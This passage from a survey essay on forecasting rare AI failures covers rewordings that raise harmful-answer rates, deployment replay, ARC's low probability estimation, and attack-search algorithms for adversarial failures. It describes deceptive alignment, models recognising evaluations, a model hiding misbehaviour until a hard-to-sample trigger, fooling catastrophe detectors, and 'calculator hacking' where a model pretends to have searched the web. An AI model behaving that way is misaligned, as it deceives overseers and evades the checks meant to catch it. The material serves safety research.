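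*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a sampler that moves step by step towards unusual outputs instead of drawing them from an altered model. Other methods estimate probabilities from a model's internals. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers these methods for probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9, where ordinary sampling takes too much compute.

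Because the estimates needed less computation, Angell and colleagues could study how much the wording of a request matters. They had Grok-3, a language model from xAI, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewordings often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance rose from about one in a million to 19% when the rewording replaced "attitudes" with "beliefs" and changed the word order. Ordinary sampling confirmed the effect. With 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of 100 original requests and to 61% of their most harmful rewordings.

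A safety test that includes only one wording of each request can therefore be badly misleading, but a sample with many wordings may predict the risk. If a share F of queries have an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F^n. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, and the resulting predictions closely matched the results for the other 70%. But they divided the rewordings at random, so both groups would have contained versions of nearly all the same requests. The result is stronger evidence about new wordings of familiar requests than about new requests. The predictions also didn't require extending a line beyond the riskiest query in the sample, which the method of Jones and colleagues does.

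### Learning from weaker agents

Searching for failures while tracking how likely they are predates today's language models. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) applied this approach to agents that had learned by trial and error to control a simulated racing car or keep a simulated human body standing. The car failed if it hit a wall, and the body failed if it fell. Each episode began with randomly chosen conditions, such as the shape of the track or the position of the body's joints.

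In the median case, the humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 random episodes. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than it took to train the agent. Because falls were so rare, it was also hard to learn which starting conditions were dangerous.

Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by using existing records from earlier in training, when the agent failed much more often. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from each starting condition. To find a failure, the tester drew 10,000 random starting conditions (1,000 for the car), ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

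In the median case, random testing needed 198 times as many episodes as the predictor-guided search to find a collision, and 3,100 times as many to find a fall. The search for a fall took about six minutes of computing, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

The same predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to estimate how often the agents failed. Uesato and colleagues sampled risky starting conditions more often, then used importance sampling to correct for this. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence, they needed 750 episodes for the car instead of 11,000, and 15,000 for the humanoid instead of 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than the reductions for finding a single failure, because an accurate estimate has to cover all the ways the agent fails.

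This approach avoids the objection that search finds irrelevant failures, because every starting condition came from the same distribution as the random tests. But it works only if the finished agent fails in ways similar to those of its weaker predecessors. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new kind, the predictor has no examples of it and may direct the tester away from it.

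### Replaying real conversations

All of these methods need a sample that represents real use. For language models, the most direct source is past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes the last answer, and has a new model write a replacement. The share of replacements that show a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast rate for the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and several models in the GPT-5 series.

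Testing a model on past conversations also reduces the risk that it behaves differently because it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were real or part of an evaluation, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of those from standard tests. The figure for replayed conversations was 5.1%, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

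The forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of one of these changed by at least a factor of 1.5 after a release, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests use prompts that caused trouble in the past and cover only some of these kinds. For the kinds they cover, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing tests.

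However, for GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate on average than a forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. That simple forecast did well because many rates hardly changed. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases.

Replay's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated and the real software around the model. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, changes in what users asked would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. This is good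 evidence that one model's conversations can represent those of its successor, at least for fairly common misbehaviour in ordinary chats. The main study left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

Replay measures failure rates directly, so it cannot measure the rarest failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times daily. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, as in importance sampling.

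### When future queries differ from the test

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the line-fitting method on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They chose prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to show a large error, the forecast from a line fitted to 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for another 2,050 prompts.

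This result is worse than that of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were more often too high than too low. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis may explain the difference. Even when the tail is straight, the usual way of fitting the line tends to make it too steep, which raises the forecast. The forecast is too low if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line, or if deployment includes a rare kind of query that is missing from the test. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries for a given substance from the same instructions. Those queries varied much less than real users' queries do, so a small sample was likely to contain the same kinds of query as a large one.

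A test can miss a prompt that appears in deployment, even when both draw from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum showed this with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. They used a search algorithm to create a few especially effective prompts, which made up 0.32% of the total. A test of 44 random prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of them, and in that case the forecast line is fitted only to the weaker prompts. A deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one, so its risk can be far above the line.

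The problem gets worse if the distribution changes. When Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line only to the mildest prompts and used it to predict results for the others, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also proved that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst case, if the deployment is large enough. So even if a developer checks that this month's queries closely resemble last month's, the riskiest ones may still be different.

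A more elaborate forecast can't solve this if a model's behaviour on common queries reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrained the model to make its rare failures easier to predict. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely. A version that changed the model as little as possible cut the error on toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2. They trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested them on the same kinds of prompt as in training, so the forecast could still fail on new kinds of query.

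New abilities can change how people use a model more abruptly than time does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and monitoring. Conversations with earlier models could not have represented tasks that those models were unable to carry out.

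Attackers violate the method's assumptions more directly, because they choose each query after seeing the answer to the last one. Jones and colleagues treat the queries in a deployment as independent draws, whereas other researchers extrapolate from repeated attempts on the same request. On the eight-digit lock, even a perfect forecast of how often random codes succeed wouldn't predict how soon a thief who listens for clicks would get in. Ordinary users adapt a little too, since they may rephrase a request after a refusal. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can enormously raise the chance of a harmful answer, even when the person isn't trying to trick the model.

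Jones and colleagues leave adaptive attackers and changes in use for later work. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests. They suggest that developers could keep updating the forecast from live queries. This would help with gradual changes in use, but an attacker with good feedback may need so few tries that the updated forecast comes too late.

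## The case that rare failures need more than sampling

Forecasts from samples extrapolate from a pattern in the test results, so they need some test queries that come close to failing. If a model misbehaves only under one unusual condition, there might be no such queries. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that developers still need to estimate the probability of this kind of catastrophic failure, and train the model until the estimate is low enough, because a change in the inputs can make the failure common.

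ARC calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never happen, even once. Destroying all life on Earth would count, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would not. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically whenever a certain condition holds, and the condition holds for one test input in a trillion. If real inputs matched the test inputs, a billion uses a day would lead to about one catastrophe every three years. If the condition were a million times as common in real use, there would be a thousand catastrophes a day.

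Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use the term low probability estimation for estimating the chance that a model's output has some unwanted property, on a stated distribution of inputs, when that chance is too small to measure by random sampling. A failure that is rare on that distribution could become common if the inputs change. An attacker could cause such a change. Ordinary release to the public could also cause it if the model behaves well only when it detects signs that it is in training, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

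### A detector, an attacker and a model

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a simple training scheme with three parts. M is the model. C is a catastrophe detector, a program that judges whether a model's output would be catastrophic and returns 1 if so and 0 if not. D is a probability distribution over inputs, which plays the part of the attacker. The scheme works on the quantity

E_{x∼D}[C(M(x))],

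which is the probability that M gives a catastrophic output on an input from D. One optimiser adjusts D to raise this probability while another adjusts M to lower it.

The Alignment Research Center imagines building C from a weaker model that developers trust. The weaker model could spend much longer on each output than M did, question M about it, run experiments and flag anything it did not understand. ARC assumes these checks would be too slow or expensive for every answer after release, so the scheme uses C only in training.

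The detector doesn't have to be reliable. If it has even a tiny chance of recognising a disguised catastrophe, the estimated probability of catastrophe will be above zero, and training can push it down. But if the model can produce a catastrophic output that the detector has no chance of recognising, the estimate will miss it. The detector may also have adversarial examples, as image networks do, so a harmless model could sometimes trigger a false alarm. If that happened more often than a deceptive model misbehaved during training, we couldn't use the estimate to tell the two models apart.

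### Where sampling and adversarial training fall short

Even with a perfect detector, the scheme needs a way to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. The obvious way is to draw inputs from D, run the model and count catastrophes. If the probability is 10^-9 and each training step uses 1,000 samples, only about one step in a million will include a catastrophe. The other steps return an estimate of zero, which gives the optimiser no information about how to change D or M.

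Adversarial training trains a model on failures that a red team or an algorithm finds by search. The Alignment Research Center lists several ways a model could still fail afterwards. Users may try kinds of input that the red team never considered, and attackers may search with more resources than the developers had. A capable model might also suspect that it is in training and avoid acting catastrophically until later. Wu and Hilton add that training against one search method generally gives weak protection against another.

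ARC therefore suggests treating the red team's whole method as the distribution D. A team that has found no catastrophic input may still have a small chance of finding one on its next try, and developers should estimate that chance.

An estimate of the probability of catastrophe needn't be precise to expose a deceptive model. ARC argues that a harmless model would almost never produce a complex catastrophic plan by accident. A deceptive model would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity and act, so its probability of catastrophe should be far higher, even if it is still too low for sampling to detect. This argument holds only if the input distribution D includes inputs convincing enough to cause such mistakes.

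### Multiplying probabilities instead of counting failures

An example in *Competing with sampling* shows how one might estimate the probability of an event that nobody has seen. Suppose that an analysis of the detector shows that it returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, and that an analysis of M and D shows that the conditions are independent. If each has a probability of 10^-6, the probability of a catastrophe is

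10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18.

Sampling would need about 10^18 inputs, since a much smaller sample would probably contain no catastrophes. Estimating the probabilities of the three conditions separately takes about a million samples each, or 3 million in total, and doesn't require finding an input that meets all three.

The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be 10^-6, a trillion times the estimate. A practical method therefore has to find both the parts of a network and the connections between them.

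The Alignment Research Center gives an example of how a method can miss such a connection. The method approximates the activations at each layer of a network with a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, and uses that to calculate the distribution at the next layer. In the example, a program's first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and stores the answer. The second layer calculates the same function again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree, so the program always outputs 1. But the method keeps no record of how the first layer got its answer, so it treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates a probability of 0.5 that the program outputs 1.

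### Tests on small transformers

Wu and Hilton compared several methods for estimating the probability of a rare output in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. The rare output was harmless, with the model's top choice for the next token being one particular target token. They drew random inputs from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters and jumbled English words, choosing each token independently. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each method had a budget of roughly 65,000 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to produce most of these events even once.

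Two of the methods used importance sampling. The first used gradients to find which tokens raised the target's score at each position in the input, and drew those tokens more often. It treated each position separately. The second started from a random input and changed one token at a time, favouring changes that raised the target's score, so it could also make use of combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton adapted this second method from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

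The other methods extrapolated from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. The simpler one fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The more elaborate one separated each final activation vector's component along a direction that favours the target from the rest of the vector. It then paired every component with every remainder, as if the two were independent, which turned 65,000 real vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Its estimate was the share of these artificial vectors that would produce the target.

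The table gives each method's typical error as a factor, converted from Wu and Hilton's average squared errors on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 10 means estimates were typically ten times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Extrapolation with a bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Extrapolation by recombining activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
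| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, combinations of tokens | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling was more accurate than the recombination method, and the version that could exploit combinations did best on the largest model. Many more samples improved the recombination method only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling. Its main problem was therefore its assumption of independence, which was wrong for these activations.

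ARC still prefers extrapolation, because importance sampling fails whenever it can't find inputs that trigger the event. Training a model to lower the importance sampling estimate is also essentially the same as adversarial training. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled summary 256 bits long. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random, which gives 2^-256. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* also says that more advanced samplers might have beaten the two it tested, so the advantage of importance sampling could be larger than the table suggests.

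*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), by Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu, revisits the comparison and objects to how it was scored. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and so gave an estimate of exactly zero, for which the original error measure is undefined. Wu and Hilton handled this by adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer estimating a real risk would not know the true probabilities and could not make that adjustment.

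Parulekar and Liu instead used a scoring rule that penalises an estimate of zero heavily but not infinitely, and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. They also added a method that breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It samples artificial activation vectors from a distribution fitted to real ones, discards those farthest from producing the target, makes varied copies of the rest, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If each round kept one vector in ten, nine rounds would reach a probability of 10^-9.

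When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method did better than the new method because its estimates tended to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Overestimating is the safer mistake when the risk is catastrophic, but it also makes harmless models harder to tell from dangerous ones.

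This is mildly encouraging for ARC, since a method that never looks for a triggering input outperformed methods that do. However, an artificial activation vector may not correspond to any real text. The true probabilities are also uncertain at the low end, because an event with a probability of 10^-9 occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its estimated probability has a standard error of about 48%. Both studies also used single tokens, random inputs and models that are tiny by current standards.

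### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It states that, for every type of network, some estimator can predict a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling in about the same computing time. The estimator receives a short explanation of how the particular network works, and must base its prediction on that instead of generalising from samples.

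*Competing with sampling* states this in symbols. Let M_θ be a network with parameters θ, whose input consists of a context c and a random part x. Let G be the estimator and π the explanation, which can be at most a constant number of times as long as θ. For every θ there should be a π such that, for every ε > 0, G takes no longer than a constant multiple of 1/ε² runs of the network, and

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

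The average of N random outputs has an expected squared error equal to the variance divided by N. When N = 1/ε², this equals the right-hand side of the formula, so G must do at least as well as averaging N samples. Without the context c, the explanation π could contain the answer. But the answer depends on c, and the same π must work for every context, so G has to use the network's structure.

ARC also requires G to be "mechanistic", a term it has not formally defined. Roughly, G may never assume that inputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has. Suppose a network takes n bits as input, a rough analysis predicts an average output of zero, and G then checks 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Random sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would estimate it as 100/2^n, counting only the inputs it checked, unless the explanation included a reason to expect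 the same output elsewhere. This strictness is useful against a model that behaves well on every input a tester is likely to try.

An estimator that only matched sampling would not help with rare failures. For a failure with probability p, the variance is about p, so N samples give an expected squared error of about p/N. An estimator that always answered zero would be useless, but its squared error would be p², which is smaller than p/N whenever N is below 1/p, so it would satisfy the inequality. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network, including those with little structure, will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the principle.

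An explanation is also useful only if someone can find it. ARC therefore proposes a second version of the principle, in which another algorithm tracks the training and builds the explanation as the network learns. If this took as much computation as the training, it would double the total. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains why studying the finished network might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled in this way, only someone who had watched the training would know what was in them.

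### Results on random networks

ARC first solved a geometric problem. In it, k random flat boundaries pass through the centre of a high-dimensional sphere, and one side of each boundary is chosen. The task is to estimate what share of the sphere lies on the chosen side of every boundary. On average the share is 2^-k, or about one in a billion for k = 30, but the exact figure depends on how the boundaries are oriented. ARC's algorithm adds the boundaries one at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation of the remaining region. *Competing with sampling* reports that the algorithm competes with sampling in theory and in practice, and that similar methods work for some random logical formulas and random matrices.

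The next problem was to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (a plain network in which each layer feeds the next) with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The algorithm tracks how the means, variances and correlations of the activations change from layer to layer, along with more complicated statistics of the same family, called cumulants. In 2025 ARC had only a sketch of a proof, but *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gave full proofs and experiments. According to Parulekar and Liu, these algorithms can beat sampling even for some low-probability events.

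These are real mathematical results, but they are about untrained networks. An optimiser has selected a trained network for unusual behaviour, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that treating such a network as random would give a terrible estimate of its chance of catastrophe. By the end of 2025, the closest ARC had come to studying a trained network was a network with a single, very wide hidden layer, in which only the final layer learns. ARC had made substantial progress on that case but had not solved it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into a useful explanation, and that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag".

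Complexity theory also limits what any such method can do. Accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficient program is at least NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that does it quickly in every case. ARC replies that a method needs to work only when it can follow the process that produced the model. For example, a random logical formula might have 100 clauses, each true for seven eighths of all assignments of its variables. The expected chance that a random assignment makes the whole formula true is (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 in a million. If someone had picked the formula because it was often true, this estimate would be far too low, but that person would have had the information needed to correct it. ARC hopes to collect the equivalent information about a model while it trains.

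### Inputs that an attacker chooses

All of these results fix the distribution of inputs before the estimator runs, but an attacker does not have to draw inputs from that distribution. An attacker who knows how the system's deployment differs from the test environment could exploit the difference. A guarantee that holds on average over random inputs would not rule this out. ARC concedes part of the point in a footnote, where it calls accuracy in every possible context "too much to ask for".

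ARC has two partial answers. First, an optimiser chooses the distribution D in the training scheme specifically to cause catastrophes, so D is not a sample of ordinary use. Second, although the matching sampling principle assumes that the inputs are uniformly random bits, a generator can turn these bits into realistic inputs, and the estimator can treat the generator and the model as one network. Neither answer helps if real attackers use inputs that the generator almost never produces.

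Developers could widen D until every possible input had some chance of appearing, but the probabilities would then be extremely small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a uniform distribution over sequences of 20 tokens gives each sequence a probability of about 10^-94. If only one sequence caused the failure, the estimator would have to distinguish a failure probability of about 10^-94 from zero.

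For ordinary use, ARC would learn the input distribution from real queries and apply its stricter methods only to the model. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* justifies this by arguing that training has heavily optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the world in that way. This is reasonable for most users, but attackers choose their inputs to fool the system. The essay also says that ARC has spent very little time on the problem of real data.

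### Matolcsi's doubts

David Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC and now works at the European AI Office, doubts that low probability estimation will become useful in the form ARC is pursuing. He explained his reasons in essays that predate most of the work on the matching sampling principle, but several of his objections also apply to the newer work.

The probability of a rare failure can depend on correlations in the world. Suppose that a model behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in two of 10,000 test prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three occurring together is 8 × 10^-12. If they always occur together, the probability is 2 × 10^-4, which is 25 million times as high. The true probability depends on the people who write prompts, so analyzing the model alone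 cannot determine it.

ARC's usual reply is that the estimate only needs to be as good as the model's own knowledge. If the model has learned that the three properties tend to go together, an analysis of its weights should reveal this. Matolcsi finds this position reasonable but points out that it gives up on predicting accidents, since there is no reason a model would have learned how often it will malfunction. He also says he never worked out what "knowing as much as the model" means. If it means extracting the probability that a scheming model assigns to getting a chance to strike, the task is to read one belief from the model, and calculations over a distribution of inputs seem to be the wrong tool.

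His broadest doubt is whether the method can work on a real language model. He imagines giving ChatGPT ten random words from a dictionary and asking how likely it is to write a reply of at least 100 words that ends in "I want to kill you". A reply could reach that ending in an enormous number of unlikely ways, and he sees no way to add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web, the probability also depends on what is online. This is a strong argument against precise estimates, but a weaker one against ARC's more modest aim of telling a model that would act catastrophically on purpose from one that would do so only by accident.

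Matolcsi also expects trouble with the training scheme. Describing a distribution of realistic inputs on which a model might misbehave is hard if nobody can name a single such input. Training against an imperfect estimate could teach the model to lower the estimate without becoming safer. A model might also wait for a signal that no test distribution is likely to contain, such as the prime factors of a number too large to factorise today. ARC agrees that D would have to be flexible enough to cover such signals, although nobody can currently sample them. Even so, Matolcsi thinks simpler estimates could be useful as a training signal, and he supports experiments on them.

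In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi argues that even a reliable but slow catastrophe detector might not help much. He compares a neural network that plays chess well with a program that finds the right move by exhaustive search. The two often agree, but they work so differently that comparing their inner workings would not reveal when the network was losing on purpose. For cases where the model can fool the detector, ARC's plan is to flag outputs that look safe for an unusual reason. Matolcsi expects this to raise false alarms whenever the model meets a new but harmless situation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the plan is mostly on hold. Its author admits to being unable to explain how the plan would work and suspects that nobody else at ARC can either.

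### What present testing can rule out

Without a working alternative, developers have to argue from tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it didn't know about. It also judged the expected harm to be low from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which is the kind random tests are most likely to miss. Anthropic acknowledged that this kind might be harder to find and more harmful than expected, and that models might recognise evaluations more often than it believed.

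The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic's overall conclusion was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They attributed the low risk mainly to the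 models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training, so their conclusion may not hold for more capable models.

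## Whether a rare failure is costly to find

The theorems about spheres and cubes prove that failures exist close to most inputs, but they don't show how to find one. A space with hundreds of dimensions has far too many directions to try one by one. Cryptographers rely on this kind of difficulty, since an attacker can check any single guess at a secret key but can't try every key. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, asked whether the same difficulty could protect a classifier, so that adversarial examples would exist but no attacker with realistic computing power could find them.

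They showed that it could not for one large family of inputs. These inputs consist of n independent parts, and the distance between two inputs is the number of parts that differ. If the failure rate is a fixed share of inputs, such as one in 1,000, an attacker can turn almost any input into a failure by changing about √n parts. The attack takes polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The attacker only needs to draw random parts and check whether an input is a failure. But the method did not work for failure rates below about 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 parts.

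### Deciding one part at a time

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, removed this limit. Suppose that the error set has probability at least ε. Their algorithm turns a random input into a failure with probability at least 1 − δ, while changing at most a constant times

√(n × ln(1/(εδ)))

parts. Its running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. Apart from the constant, the number of changes is the smallest that any method could guarantee. The name "computational concentration of measure" refers to results like this, in which an algorithm finds the nearby failure that an ordinary concentration theorem only proves to exist.

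The algorithm goes through the parts in order and never returns to an earlier one. It keeps track of F, the chance of a failure if the parts settled so far stay fixed and the rest are random. At each part, it finds the value that would raise F the most, then applies three rules:

1. If the best value would multiply F by at least e^λ, use it.
2. Otherwise, if the original value would multiply F by e^(−λ) or less, replace it with the best value.
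3. Otherwise, keep the original value.

The number λ sets how large an effect has to be before the algorithm acts. A good choice is λ = √(2 ln(1/ε)/n).

For example, suppose a machine has four switches and fails when at least three are on. Five of the 16 settings fail, so ε is 0.3125 and λ is 0.76. The algorithm therefore acts if it can multiply F by at least 2.14, or if the original value would multiply F by 0.47 or less. The table shows the algorithm's steps, starting from the setting off, off, on, off.

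| Switch | F before | F if on | F if off | Original | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.13 | off | turn on |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | off | keep |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | on | keep |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | off | turn on |

This produces a failure after two changes, the fewest possible from that setting. Over all 16 settings, the algorithm makes 1.125 changes on average, compared with a minimum of 1.0625. It makes an unnecessary change only from the setting off, on, on, on. That setting already fails, but the algorithm turns on the first switch before checking the others.

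The algorithm always ends at a failure if its values of F are exact. A value that would bring F to zero always triggers the second rule, so F never reaches zero. After the last part, F must be either 0 or 1, so it is 1.

To see why few changes are enough, follow the logarithm of F, which has to rise by ln(1/ε) in total. Each change gains at least λ, while random variation in the parts costs at most λ²/2 per part on average. If K is the average number of changes, then

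λK − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε).

With the chosen λ, this gives K ≤ √(2n ln(1/ε)). For 10,000 parts and a failure rate of one in a million, K is at most 526. The existence theorem shows that 99% of inputs in the same case are within 430 changes of a failure, so the algorithm's limit is only about 22% higher than the theorem's.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's earlier method measured how much a part would add to F, not how much it would multiply F. If F starts at one in a million, a drop to zero subtracts only one in a million, so their method could let the only chance of a failure disappear.

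### Why extremely rare failures stay out of reach

In practice, nobody knows F, so the algorithm estimates it by filling in the remaining parts at random many times and counting the failures. Estimating a chance of one in a million to within about 10% takes around 100 million random completions, and the algorithm has to make new estimates at every part. If F becomes too small to estimate, the algorithm stops without a result, but Etesami and colleagues proved that this rarely happens.

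The running time therefore grows with 1/ε. On the eight-digit lock without clicks, the first rule would set each digit correctly, since the right digit multiplies F by ten. But F starts at 10^-8, so the algorithm would need to try hundreds of millions of random codes to detect the difference, and by then it would probably have opened the lock by chance.

An attacker who can run the algorithm can also run enough random tests to find some failure. The algorithm's advantage is that it finds a failure close to an input the attacker chooses, so a failure rate that looks harmless can put nearly every input at risk. But the theorem doesn't explain how a search finds failures that millions of random tests miss. Such a search needs more informative feedback than a yes or no.

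Polynomial time can still mean a lot of computation. The algorithm can also find the roughly 3,000 replacements, among a million training examples, that turn a 1% chance of a bad model into near certainty. But each check requires training a model from scratch, and estimating a 1% chance to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 checks.

The theorem also covers sequences in which each part depends on the earlier ones, such as text that a language model writes token by token. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has a one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful. An attacker who could overwrite tokens as the model wrote would need to replace at most 136 on average to make the answer harmful, using only tokens the model might have chosen itself. Ordinary chat interfaces don't let users do this.

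The method is less efficient on the sphere. In n dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, failures lie within about 1/√n of most points, but Etesami and colleagues guarantee only that the method finds one within about 1/n^(1/4). For n = 500, those distances are 0.04 and 0.21.

### What blind search cannot do

Etesami and colleagues also proved that the algorithm has to use the results of earlier checks. Their proof uses a system that has a secret value for each of n bits and fails whenever at least half of the input's bits match their secret values. About half of all inputs fail, but it is difficult to find a failure near a particular input that doesn't fail.

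With 10,000 bits, a typical input that doesn't fail is 34 matches short of failing. An attacker who knew the secret values could cause a failure by changing 34 wrong bits. An attacker searching blindly doesn't know which bits are wrong, so each change is about as likely to lose a match as to gain one. If the attacker may change 50 bits, at least 42 of them must be wrong for the attack to succeed, which happens less than once in a million tries. With a million bits, where the typical shortfall is 337 matches and the attacker may change 500 bits, the chance per try is about 10^-55.

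Etesami and colleagues describe this lower bound as exponential in their abstract, but the theorem itself shows that the number of blind tries needed grows faster than any power of n, provided the tries stay fairly close to the original input.

An attacker who uses earlier answers can do far better. The attacker starts with one input that doesn't fail and one that does, and considers the sequence of inputs that turns the first into the second one bit at a time. Repeatedly halving this sequence finds, in about 13 checks, two neighboring inputs of which only one fails. The failing one has exactly 5,000 matches. If the attacker changes any one of its bits, the failure disappears only if that bit matched. After about 10,000 checks, the attacker knows every secret value and can change the right 34 bits of the original input. This method requires knowing the form of the rule, whereas the algorithm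 of Etesami and colleagues works for any error set.

The shortcut also requires checking inputs that are much too far from the original to serve as the final attack. Etesami and colleagues proved that these distant checks are necessary. If an attacker checks only inputs within the permitted distance, every answer before the first success is "no failure". The attacker could have predicted those answers, so they give no guidance, and the search is no better than one that chooses all its inputs in advance.

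This argument applies only when the system answers just yes or no. If it also reported how many bits matched, the attacker could change a different single bit of the original input in each check and see whether the count went up. After 10,000 checks, the attacker would know the correct value of every bit.

### One step along the gradient

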